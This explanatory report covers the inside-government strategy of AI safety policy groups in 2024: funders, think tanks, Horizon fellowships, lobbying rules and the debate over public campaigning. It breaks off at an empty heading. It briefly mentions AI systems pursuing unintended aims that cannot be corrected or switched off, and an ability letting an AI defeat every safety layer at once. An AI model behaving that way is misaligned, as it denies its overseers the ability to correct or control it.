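# The quiet, inside-government strategy of AI safety policy groups in 2024

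## Who the AI safety policy groups were, and where they stood at the end of 2023

AI safety policy groups are organisations, most of them nonprofits, that want governments to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, meaning the risk that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. People in the field worry mainly that someone might use a capable model to help build a weapon, such as an engineered virus, or that a system might come to pursue aims its makers never intended and that nobody could then correct it or switch it off.

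In 2024 most of these groups tried to influence governments from within. They paid for specialists to sit in legislators' offices, wrote papers for officials, supplied staff to new government institutes and briefed politicians in private. This is the quiet strategy, or inside work. The alternative is public campaigning, or outside work, which uses the press, advertising, protest, petitions or elections to move public opinion until politicians feel they have to act. The preference for inside work predated 2024. According to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, people worried about AI had long tended to take jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks. But until 2023 few politicians paid attention to the subject.

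### How 2023 brought the risk to governments

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months many people had used a language model for the first time. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. The institute counts 31,810 signatures. No leading lab paused. The letter also had a longer and less famous list of requests, including a regulator dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm, all of which officials could work on without stopping anyone's research.

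Two months later came a much shorter text. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published one sentence, which called for the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. There was no policy in the sentence at all, which presumably helps explain how scientists who were alarmed by the technology and executives who were selling it could both put their names to it. It also meant that a signature committed nobody to very much. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, had signed, and in 2024 he was still asking "what is the threat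 or the harm that we're trying to stop" before he would legislate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. (The quotation comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35*, so the group was at least candid about it.)

Governments took up the language that autumn. On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint text with the European Union. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned problems of control as well as misuse. It did not require any government to regulate AI. The governments promised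 research, cooperation and more meetings. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and France would host a full one a year later. In the week before the summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced an AI Safety Institute, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI.

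The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society bodies as confirmed attendees. They include the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, RAND and Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, as well as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which work mostly on harms AI already causes. No protest group is listed. The evidence that the safety groups had influence is weaker. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Alexander Berger (2024), who runs Open Philanthropy, wrote that organisations it funded had contributed to both the summit and the executive order, though he allowed that the role of the funding was sometimes modest. He was well placed to know where the money went, but he was reviewing his own organisation's year and did not specify which grantee had done what, so his account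 is only a participant's claim.

### The kinds of organisation

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began funding AI safety in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). AI was only one of its causes, and the more than $750 million a year that Berger reports also paid for malaria nets, housing reform and farm animal welfare. For a while it had a rival in the field, the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which it expected to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. FTX collapsed in late 2022, leaving Open Philanthropy as the funder of a large share of the work. An earlier Open Philanthropy post, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, describes the grants as supporting both research into good governance ideas and "practice and influence", meaning work to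 get companies and governments to adopt them.

Much of that money went to think tanks. RAND, which has advised the US military since the 1940s, received $10.5 million in October 2023 to spend as its president, Jason Matheny, saw fit. According to Open Philanthropy's grant page, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, he divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund meant to inform policymakers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, opened in early 2019 with Open Philanthropy as its main funder and expected to receive more than $100 million in total by 2025. Within about two years, it had former staff at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress. The people such think tanks supply to government may matter more than the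 papers they publish.

Fellowship programmes only supply people. A policy fellow is a specialist who works in a legislator's office, an agency or a think tank for a fixed term while an outside programme pays the salary. In the AI safety world the main example was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy incubated. Horizon trains people who know AI or biotechnology, matches them with a host and funds them for a year or two. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it takes no policy positions and leaves the agenda to fellows and hosts. Such arrangements are common in Washington. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon among dozens of programmes, including the Geological Society of America's.

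Until late 2023, the contest for influence ran largely through think tanks and congressional fellowships, according to Borderlon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. Then the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety each registered their first lobbyists and spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of the year. Critics in the article saw the lobbying as a well-funded smokescreen for heading off regulation and competition. These were small sums in a crowded field. Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* cites a count by OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, showing that the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 460 in 2023. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, 85 percent of the lobbyists hired on AI issues in 2023 worked for corporations or for trade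 groups aligned with them.

The new government AI safety institutes are part of the state and do not lobby it. By the end of 2023, Britain had its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), and the United States had announced its own (US AISI) inside the standards agency NIST. They are relevant here because they gave people from the safety field a place to work as officials.

The remaining groups organize protests, and PauseAI is the best known of them. It wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its demonstrations were often very small. Transformer repeats an explanation from Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI's American branch, that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

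### How policy gets made

A group that wants to bind companies in the United States generally needs a law. A bill has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and then the president has to sign it. It first goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing or a vote, and most bills get no further. Party leaders can influence the committees but seldom take over their work. When Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, gathered executives and researchers in 2023 to talk about AI, he said the aim was to "supplement, not supplant" committee work, Roll Call reported. Members rely on staff to read bills and draft amendments, and an aide who covers technology usually covers several other subjects too, so one well-informed fellow in the right office can have considerable influence.

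Each year Congress has to fund the government, and it also passes a bill that authorises defence programmes. Because these "must-pass" bills almost always get through, members try to attach smaller measures to them. This route suits a group with a modest, technical request and no public following, but it is risky because the negotiators who settle the final text can drop a measure as quietly as a member added it.

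An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It doesn't need approval from Congress, and it can take effect the day the president signs it. But a president can use only the powers that the Constitution and existing laws provide, and the next president can cancel the order with a signature. Britain's system is roughly similar. Ministers can set up a new body inside a department without an act of Parliament, but imposing a legal duty on AI companies would normally require one.

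American tax law also shapes what each group may do. A 501(c)(3) nonprofit can take tax-deductible gifts, but it may lobby only within limits and may not back candidates. The rules don't count everything said to a legislator as lobbying. They exempt balanced analysis of a problem and technical advice that a committee has requested in writing, so a think tank can spend much of its time with congressional staff and stay well within the limits. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. Groups that want both sets of benefits often set up a pair of organizations, as the Center for AI Safety did with its separate Action Fund. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a 501(c)(4) operating on a far larger scale than anyone lobbying on AI safety in 2023, with ties to three political action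 committees, which raise and spend money on American elections.

### Inside is not the same as invisible

Plenty of activity falls between inside and outside work. The extinction statement, for example, was public, but its influence came from the standing of its signatories. A group can also do both kinds of work. The Future of Life Institute ran the pause letter in March 2023 and attended the Bletchley summit that November.

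Inside work can be public. A briefing written for a senator is still inside work if the group then posts it on its website. *AI Lobby Expands* explains that organisations must file quarterly disclosure forms if they discuss specific laws with officials or their staff. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and the Center for AI Safety told its newsletter readers that its Action Fund lobbies.

The conversations themselves rarely leave a record. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Varun Krovi, who ran government relations for the Action Fund, said that educational meetings build trust because "you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill". That may well be good lobbying, but it makes credit hard to assign, since a meeting without a request leaves nothing to compare with the law that follows. The surviving record shows who paid and who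 worked where much better than it shows who persuaded whom. Participants fill the gap with their own recollections, and critics tend to infer influence from the funding. Both have some value as evidence, but a grant to a think tank does not show that the think tank changed a minister's mind.

For each thing the groups tried in 2024, this report covers what access they gained, such as jobs, meetings or a place in policy discussions, what policy resulted that officials would probably not have adopted anyway, and how much of that policy was still in place in December 2026. There is less evidence about the policy that resulted than about access. By December 2026, the governments in both London and Washington had changed, with Labour replacing the Conservatives in July 2024 and Donald Trump replacing Biden in January 2025.

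## Why the groups avoided public campaigns

Much of what outsiders know about the groups' reasons comes from arguments among people in the field on web forums. The main defence of inside work from 2024 is a four-paragraph post by Trevor Levin, who helped allocate Open Philanthropy's money for AI governance and wrote in a personal capacity. He posted it that spring under the username tlevin on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, and the replies are several times as long as the post. Such exchanges are good evidence of how people in the field argued, but weaker evidence of why any particular group kept quiet, because people who give private briefings for a living have a strong incentive to find good reasons for doing so.

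The Overton window is the range of ideas that politicians can take seriously without looking extreme. Campaigners often hope to shift it by demanding something well outside it, so that what they would settle for looks moderate. Levin thought his colleagues relied on this too heavily. An extreme demand can also narrow the window, he wrote, and people who think in terms of windows tend to miss this because trying to open a real window doesn't close it.

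### The ratchet argument

A ratchet turns one way and does not slip back. In Levin's experience, effective people in Washington mostly look for small measures that are worth having and that leave less to ask for next time. The argument needs four premises:

1. Officials will accept a small measure now and would refuse a large one.
2. The small measure does some good in its own right.
3. It is hard to undo.
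4. It makes the large measure easier to get later, and there is enough time for a "later".

Levin's example was the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. He considered these a minor request compared with licensing or a pause. But to collect reports, the government needs an office with the legal power to demand them, and staff who learn what the reports mean and how to explain them to other departments. A later government that wants stricter rules has an office and a legal power that can be "expanded rather than created", and by then it seems natural for officials to have this information. Levin thought none of this would have happened if advocates had worked only on their ideal policy.

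The third premise is the weak one, since Trump cancelled the executive order on his first day back in office. Levin's other example, the farm lobby, is a much better example of a ratchet. He says it quietly makes friends with everybody and has gradually built up subsidies of more than $10 billion a year. But those subsidies are based on acts of Congress, and the people who receive them would notice losing them and vote accordingly. Few people outside the field would have missed the reporting rules. So a ratchet may need a constituency to defend its gains, which private briefings don't create.

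Another commenter, who claimed long experience of Washington, disputed the first premise, arguing that Congress now passes fewer bills than in any modern period, so those that pass tend to be big, either landmark laws such as Obamacare or must-pass packages. The commenter could not think of anyone influential who relied on small wins and asked Levin for examples. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because must-pass packages are where modest requests tend to get in.

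A less obvious worry is that small requests make the problem look small. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. He made this complaint about SB 1047, the California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024. In his view, the bill gave everyone who followed it the impression that annual safety reports could more or less deal with the danger, and that talk of AI killing everybody was not for serious people. If he is right, legislators who have voted for a reporting law may feel that AI is taken care of, which would make further laws harder to pass.

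The two camps may differ most over the second premise. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, suggested in 2026 that insiders picture safety as a stack of imperfect layers, such as testing, audits, incident reports and liability, while outsiders doubt that the stack will hold. How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. If four layers each miss one danger in five, and their misses are independent, one danger in 625 gets past all four. But if a single ability, such as long-range planning, lets an AI system defeat every layer at once, one in five still gets through, however many layers officials add. Segerie thinks that rules on paper fail for different enough reasons (political, technical, legal) to be worth stacking. He is less sure of the technical safeguards the rules depend on.

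A commenter using the name Akash challenged the fourth premise, suggesting that small wins appeal to optimists and that anyone who thinks the danger is grave should want more. Levin answered that pessimists face the same choice of strategy. Even if only drastic measures will do, he argued, someone with five years is probably better placed by 2029 after winning a little in 2024 and a little more in 2026. He conceded that with only about three years, small wins would not have time to build on one another, and it would be better to take "a 2% shot" at the policy one really believes in.

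That concedes a lot. Many people in this field expect very capable systems soon, and so do the companies. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website for Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that the heads of AI labs speak of AI systems that do research better than humans within one to four years. Soares and Yudkowsky hope the labs are wrong, but they don't know that, and neither did Levin. He also gave no estimate of the ratchet's own chance of success, so it can't be compared with the 2 percent. By December 2024 the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, was already concluding that the opening ChatGPT had created was too small for the policy groups' ambitions. A believer in ratchets could take that as a reason to have asked for less, though a sceptic would point to the two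 years already spent.

### Radical proposals and guilt by association

Levin's other main reason was that one group's extreme proposals can discredit other groups. Congressional staff have very little time, so they judge an unfamiliar idea largely by whether its backers seem credible and whether other sensible people agree. They also can't easily tell one group worried about AI from another. If both are true, an extreme proposal from one group hurts the credibility of all the others, including those that would never have made it.

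Levin's example was a *TIME* article in which MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Levin kept hearing "bombing datacenters" in Washington as the standard example of an extreme idea. It sometimes seemed to make milder ideas look reasonable, but people also cited it, sometimes as proof that the "doomers" were crazy and often as a sign that they were socially clumsy and did not understand politics. He could not decide whether the pause letter had done good or harm. He did not object to the one-sentence extinction statement or to Geoffrey Hinton's public warnings after leaving Google, because neither called for anyone in particular to do anything radical. His argument was therefore not a reason to keep quiet about extinction, though groups could easily use it as one.

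Akash had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers outside the AI safety world questions such as "what sorts of things annoy you about meetings", which was unusual in this debate. They disliked visitors who were uninformed or rude, wasted their time, or had nothing specific for them to do. None complained that ideas were too radical. The complaint closest to Levin's worry was about people who think their idea is wonderful and get upset that it also needs a committee's approval and somebody else's budget. Akash also found that many policymakers were curious about the more speculative dangers.

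Levin replied that being radical and being annoying are separate faults that often occur together. Stranger proposals need better explanations, and big proposals are usually procedurally complicated as well. Amending the law on export controls is a modest, simple request compared with creating an agency to license the training of AI models. His reply is partly fair, but it turns a warning against radical proposals into a warning against presenting them badly. Akash's survey has limits too. He gives only a rough count, and people may be too polite to tell a visitor from the AI safety world that AI safety people sound mad. What annoys an official in a meeting is also different from what would make that official vote no. Still, the survey is evidence from the people whose reactions were in dispute, while Levin offered only his own impressions of Washington.

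Soares goes further than Akash. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They will respond with embarrassment if the speaker seems embarrassed to mention extinction, but are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. He wants people who work in AI policy, perhaps more than anyone else, to say what they believe "loudly and often".

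The fullest case for going to the public came from Holly Elmore, later the head of PauseAI's American branch, in the autumn of 2023. Inside work, she argued, was a habit left over from the years when AI risk sounded like science fiction and nobody outside would listen. ChatGPT had changed that, and polls showed large majorities in favour of slowing down. Public support would give politicians some protection against the industry's lobbyists, and it would mean that safety groups had to give away less in negotiation. Even independent testers of AI models would gain, since a company under public pressure could less easily refuse them access. Campaigners would not have to draft laws. Their job was to make clear what the laws should achieve, and "pause" was a demand that anybody could understand and few could twist. She pointed to votes for women, the abolition of slavery and the prohibition of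 alcohol in the United States as changes that public campaigners had helped to win. (Prohibition lasted thirteen years, so outside work can fail to lock things in as well.)

Elmore drew on her background in animal advocacy to answer the fear of guilt by association. She said radical vegans make it easier for the reasonable ones to get in the door. One group could campaign against the meat company Tyson Foods while another praised it for investing in cultivated meat. Some readers who had also campaigned for animals remembered it differently. One had spent years working for a ban on fur farming. When he told people this, they often began by saying they disapproved of throwing paint on fur coats and letting animals out of cages, which his organisation had never done.

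### What the research on radical flanks can settle

Levin had asked for systematic studies because both sides could trade anecdotes like these endlessly. When he put the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter warned that many of the studies he wanted probably did not exist, but listed some findings in favour of bold demands. One was anchoring, in which the first figure people hear pulls their later judgements towards it. Others concerned people who hide an opinion until somebody else voices it, and "radical flanks", the parts of a movement with more extreme aims or methods than the rest. Levin called the reply "all pretty compelling", which suggests that he held his view fairly loosely.

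The most careful test of radical flanks is by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate. Each participant read about two campaign groups. The first had either moderate or radical aims and used either peaceful or radical methods. In the animal rights experiment, the moderate aim was kinder farms and the radical aim was an end to all use of animals for food. Radical methods included blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks in blood. The second group was always the same, with moderate aims and peaceful methods. The researchers then measured average support for the second group.

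| The first group | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful methods | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical aims, peaceful methods | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate aims, radical methods | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, radical methods | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When the first group used radical methods, support for the second, more moderate group rose modestly in both experiments. Participants seem to have identified more with the moderates because they looked less extreme by comparison. Radical aims did not significantly affect support for the moderates in either experiment, but they sharply reduced support for the group that held them, from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights version.

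The second row of the table is closest to PauseAI, which makes a radical demand and protests peacefully. For such a group, the results support neither Levin's fear nor Elmore's hope. The design also leaves out most of what worried Levin. The participants were members of the public, not legislative staff, and they read the two descriptions within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easier to see. No lobbyist told them that the two groups were really the same people. Simpson and colleagues note that opponents who convinced the public of this could cancel or even reverse the effect.

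Other studies also have mixed results. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protest lowered support for the movement in six experiments and for the cause in five of them. In *The Radical Flank*, radicals raised support for the moderates in an experiment about a dispute over university catering, but in another about fracking, the only effect was lower support for the radicals themselves. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen concluded that radicals usually either help or harm moderates, and that harm is more likely when there is violence.

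Studies of politicians are rarer but more relevant. Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested how 269 Belgian politicians reacted to protests and found that the protesters' numbers and unity influenced them most. A larger experiment with 1,003 local politicians, *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, found that politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests, while big crowds mainly influenced what a party put on its agenda. AI protesters in 2024 were peaceful, but they were few, and the wider field did not agree on what to ask for. This evidence suggests that an official would probably have ignored them, which is a reason to doubt that small protests help but little reason to fear them.

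There is also a recent case outside the laboratory, the British group Just Stop Oil, which spent three years disrupting traffic, sport and art galleries to stop new oil and gas licences. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, found that it got far more press than larger and gentler organisations. Press articles on licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, following a wave of protests. Yet in a small survey that July, only 17 of 250 people could say roughly what the group wanted, and only 16 percent of the public viewed it favourably. The researchers saw no lasting effect on opinion about climate change or licences, and thought it impossible to say whether any party would have acted differently without the protests. The campaign therefore appears to have made people think more about the issue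 without persuading anyone. None of the researchers cited here studied AI or congressional aides, so Levin's question is still open.

### Keeping AI out of party politics

At the height of the protests, the British energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party "the political wing of Just Stop Oil". Support for a ban on new licences fell that summer, mostly among Conservative voters, and later recovered. Berglund and colleagues attribute the dip more to the government's arguments than to the protesters, but many AI safety people wanted to avoid this kind of partisan split. A bill can rarely pass the US Senate without votes from both parties, and when one party adopts a cause, the other party's voters and politicians tend to lose enthusiasm for it. A public campaign can encourage a party to adopt the cause, so, the argument goes, it is better to talk quietly to both sides while neither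 has a position.

Elmore accepted most of this. If Donald Trump announced that he wanted to pause AI, she wrote, the word "pause" would become useless overnight, and people who dislike him would start warming to AI companies. She called politicisation the biggest downside of advocacy and suggested limiting it by building a broad and varied coalition. That suggestion was rather thin, and one reader told her so. He thought Congress was sounding sensible and bipartisan, and he did not want anyone to disrupt that. He also wondered whether Microsoft's executives would have signed the extinction statement if protests against AI companies had begun half a year earlier.

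But silence helps only if it keeps the subject neutral, and Elmore thought AI would become political whatever the safety groups did. If they stayed out, the public would hear about it from companies and politicians. She seems to have been right that it would become political. By 2026 Segerie, who generally defends inside work, was remarking that the inside work of a $200 million political fund could come to nothing because American voters did not want a data centre next door. Warnings about extinction had little to do with that fight. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalled experts in Berkeley telling her that extinction was too "weird" for a mass movement and that politicians would shy away from it. Three years later Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, was calling it the country's most urgent priority. But Romney had also worked on an AI safety bill as a senator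 in 2024, so his example doesn't show whether inside work or public campaigning changes politicians' minds.

### Tax limits on lobbying

Tax law was a more mundane reason. Most of these groups were 501(c)(3) nonprofits, whose lobbying limits are tightest for appeals to the public. Under an optional spending test, a group with a budget of $2 million a year may spend $250,000 on lobbying. Only a quarter of that, $62,500, may go to "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about particular legislation. The test caps total lobbying at $1 million a year, whatever the group's budget. Private foundations also face a penalty tax on grants that they earmark for lobbying. These rules encourage cautious, foundation-funded groups to write papers and train fellows rather than campaign publicly.

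However, the limit is much narrower than people tend to assume. An advertisement that warns about AI, or a march for a pause, counts as grassroots lobbying only if it takes a side on specific legislation and tells people to contact their representatives. The Future of Life Institute could publish its pause letter as an ordinary 501(c)(3) because the letter was not about a bill. A group that wants to campaign for a bill can do so through a 501(c)(4), though its donors then lose their tax deduction. Tax law therefore helps explain why so much of the money went into research and training, but not why there were so few marches.

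### Hostile press and the value of looking ordinary

By early 2024, critics were describing the AI safety field's first lobbying efforts as a smokescreen paid for by billionaires. One funder supported so many of the organisations that bad press for one also reflected on the others. Such stories do more harm to a group that relies on officials' trust than to one that relies on public support. One Open Philanthropy staff member, writing in a personal capacity, admitted that the funder had published less of its thinking on advocacy than would be ideal, because the environment was increasingly adversarial and openness could undermine the organisations it worked with. The staff member liked a PauseAI protest at which demonstrators gave Meta's employees copies of a research paper, but worried that calling for a pause might put off the experts to whom policymakers defer.

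Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, thought that this caution had gone badly wrong. In 2025 he drew up a list of people working on AI governance in America to show that researchers greatly outnumbered advocates. Although everything in it came from public web pages, he decided not to publish it because so many of the people on it valued discretion. He wrote that some organisations that seemed to him to be about catastrophic risk tried hard to look like mainstream think tanks with a broad range of interests, while others wanted to avoid attacks from politicians such as the Republican senator Ted Cruz.

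He argued that the disguise fails whether or not politicians believe it. If they believe it, they have no particular reason to call the group when an AI emergency comes, since Washington has thousands of other policy experts, most of them better connected. If they see through it, they have caught the group clumsily misrepresenting itself, and they won't call either. Besides, anyone who explains the danger of AI clearly enough to persuade a listener has also revealed what they work on.

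Green-Lowe had his own reasons to be annoyed, since most of the field's big donors had turned his group down and he expected his staff to be looking for other jobs soon. He named no organisation, so nobody can check how common the practice was. The first half of his dilemma is also too hasty. RAND had been advising the US military for decades before it took Open Philanthropy's money, and an official might well prefer advice on AI from an institution known for other things. The second half is harder to answer. Under Levin's post, one commenter who disclaimed any wish to slow AI down advised the movement to place serious people in congressional offices, where they could make small requests that would sabotage AI "without looking so". There is no sign that anyone took this advice, but it closely matches what hostile journalists suspected, and a group that is vague about its purpose will struggle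 to prove them wrong.

### The few people who decide

The last reason is that only a handful of officials have any real say on many questions about AI. They know each other and listen to people they trust. A campaign spends its money on millions of people who don't make these decisions, and it may irritate the officials. Segerie made this case at length in a 2026 essay on what he calls the invisible half of AI governance. He says about 70 percent of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker.

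Segerie describes three ways to behave in a meeting. Visitors who use the "bazooka" deliver prepared talking points regardless of what the official needs. The "useful assistant" asks what the official is working on this month and sends a short note about it, even if the subject is not the one the assistant cares about most. After weeks or months of this, the official may call with a question that does matter, and the assistant has become a trusted adviser who can speak frankly. As an example of what patience can achieve, Segerie says that CeSIA got questions about whistleblower protection and thresholds for severe risk into the Hiroshima AI Process, a scheme started by the G7 countries in which AI companies publicly answer a list of questions.

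Which style works depends on who holds power. In France, Segerie argues, the executive does, because the president dominates the system and the main legislation on AI comes from the European Union. Perhaps three or four people matter, and offending one means offending them all. A parliament has hundreds of members, so one failed meeting does little harm and a confrontational approach is tolerable. He accepts that briefing legislators makes more sense in Britain, where the campaign group ControlAI has briefed more than 140 of them.

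This makes the argument harder to apply to Washington. A handful of officials can write an executive order, but a law needs majority support in Congress, and the insiders had not yet reached most members. In December 2024, Green-Lowe met people from at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover staff at AI companies. Some of those offices belonged to members of the Judiciary Committee.

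One of Segerie's readers, who works in the same French circles, doubted that CeSIA had caused some of the successes for which it took partial credit. He also argued that outsiders can't criticise work they don't see, so bad work doesn't hurt the reputation of whoever did it. If only three or four officials matter, one inept group can spoil things for everyone without anybody finding out. He thought that trusted advisers also come under pressure to flatter officials and avoid unwelcome subjects, and that an insider who does so slows progress. He recommended staying inside but explaining openly what one thinks and why, so that officials' trust rests on the adviser having been right.

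Segerie had seen some of this himself, and warned that an assistant who never says what they believe ends up a sycophant. But one of his main measures of success, how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations, makes the problem worse. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite the language they were already comfortable with, so frequent citations may mean that the officials have influenced the adviser. Segerie takes the point seriously. He also withdrew an early draft's claim that the general public has no power, since child safety leads the AI agenda in several countries mainly because voters care about it. Public opinion also provides some of the best material for private briefings. His own group uses a poll showing nine-to-one support in France for "red lines" on AI to assure political advisers that they can safely back the idea.

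Access to the executive also depends on who holds office, and Segerie concedes that an election can end most of it. Legislatures and public pressure work more slowly, he writes, but hold up better against a single hostile administration. Britain and the United States both held national elections in 2024, the year these groups were getting to know officials in London and Washington.

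## The Horizon fellows in Congress and federal agencies

A fellowship programme depends less on any one election than a trusted adviser does, because it can find new hosts when the old ones lose. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has placed AI and biotechnology specialists with both parties, is the main test of this in Washington. Its history also shows how press attention affects a little-known programme.

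### Where Horizon came from

Remco Zwetsloot got the idea for the Horizon fellowship while hiring at CSET, the Georgetown think tank where he studied the AI workforce. He kept meeting people who knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that hiring them was risky, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He knew of few programmes that could train technical people in policy. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate one, since Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and did not yet have a legal entity.

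Open Philanthropy issued the first call for applications, which closed in September 2021, under its own name and stated its motive openly. It listed managing the long-term effects of technologies such as AI and biotechnology among its top priorities, and said US government policy would shape those technologies. The first fellows started work in 2022, and Horizon became a separate organisation the same year.

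Open Philanthropy put almost $3 million into Horizon's first cohort. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of sources. It has a range of donors, but their contributions are very unequal. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list of grants to the institute, shows $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and $140,000 from all other donors. In 2022 the largest listed grant, $6.5 million, came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy people in technology. Such lists can miss individual donors, and a large grant may cover several years.

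### How a placement works

Applicants answer written questions, give interviews and references, and do a short paid work test. Successful applicants train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, on how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers. They then approach offices that interest them, while Horizon makes introductions and coaches them for interviews. Each office decides whom to take. In the first round, anyone on the think tank or executive branch track who had not found a host within two months had to leave the programme, though the risk of this seems to have been small. A placement lasts a year, or six months for junior fellows, and can be renewed once.

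Horizon pays the fellow's salary, and the host office directs the work. A fellow in Congress may research a subject, brief the member, prepare for hearings, build coalitions and draft legislation. A fellow in an agency may write policy documents and coordinate with other departments. Ordinary aides and officials do the same work, so in practice the host gets an extra staff member at no cost.

Congressional offices wanted expert fellows before Horizon existed. Open Philanthropy noted in its call that in 2019 a hundred offices were interested in 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that has run fellowships for half a century. Congress once had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it abolished in the 1990s. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, that office cost $45 million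 a year in today's money. Good Ventures' 2023 grant to Horizon was about a quarter of that.

Horizon has grown steadily. Around 2024, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, counted more than 50 placements. The 2025 and 2026 figures below come from Horizon's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which repeats Horizon's latest call for applications.

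| Date | Size | Base pay, fellows | Base pay, junior fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | More than a dozen AI fellows at work | $105,000 | $70,000 |
| Mid-2025, recruiting for 2026 | More than 85 fellows and alumni | $113,000 | $75,000 |
| Mid-2026, recruiting for 2027 | More than 100 fellows and alumni | $130,000 | $78,000 |

Most fellows stay in the field. Founders Pledge reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship at the time was still in policy or public service, and by July 2026 Horizon reported that over 90 percent of alumni had moved into full-time policy and government jobs. "Policy" includes think tanks, so the share in public service is unknown. TechCongress, an older programme for technologists, reported a much lower figure in *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), 30 of 130 fellows, but it counted only those who became full-time congressional staff.

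It is harder to say how many fellows would have gone into policy without Horizon, since people who apply for a policy fellowship are presumably already interested in it. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors at the time, but still thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

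### What Politico documented

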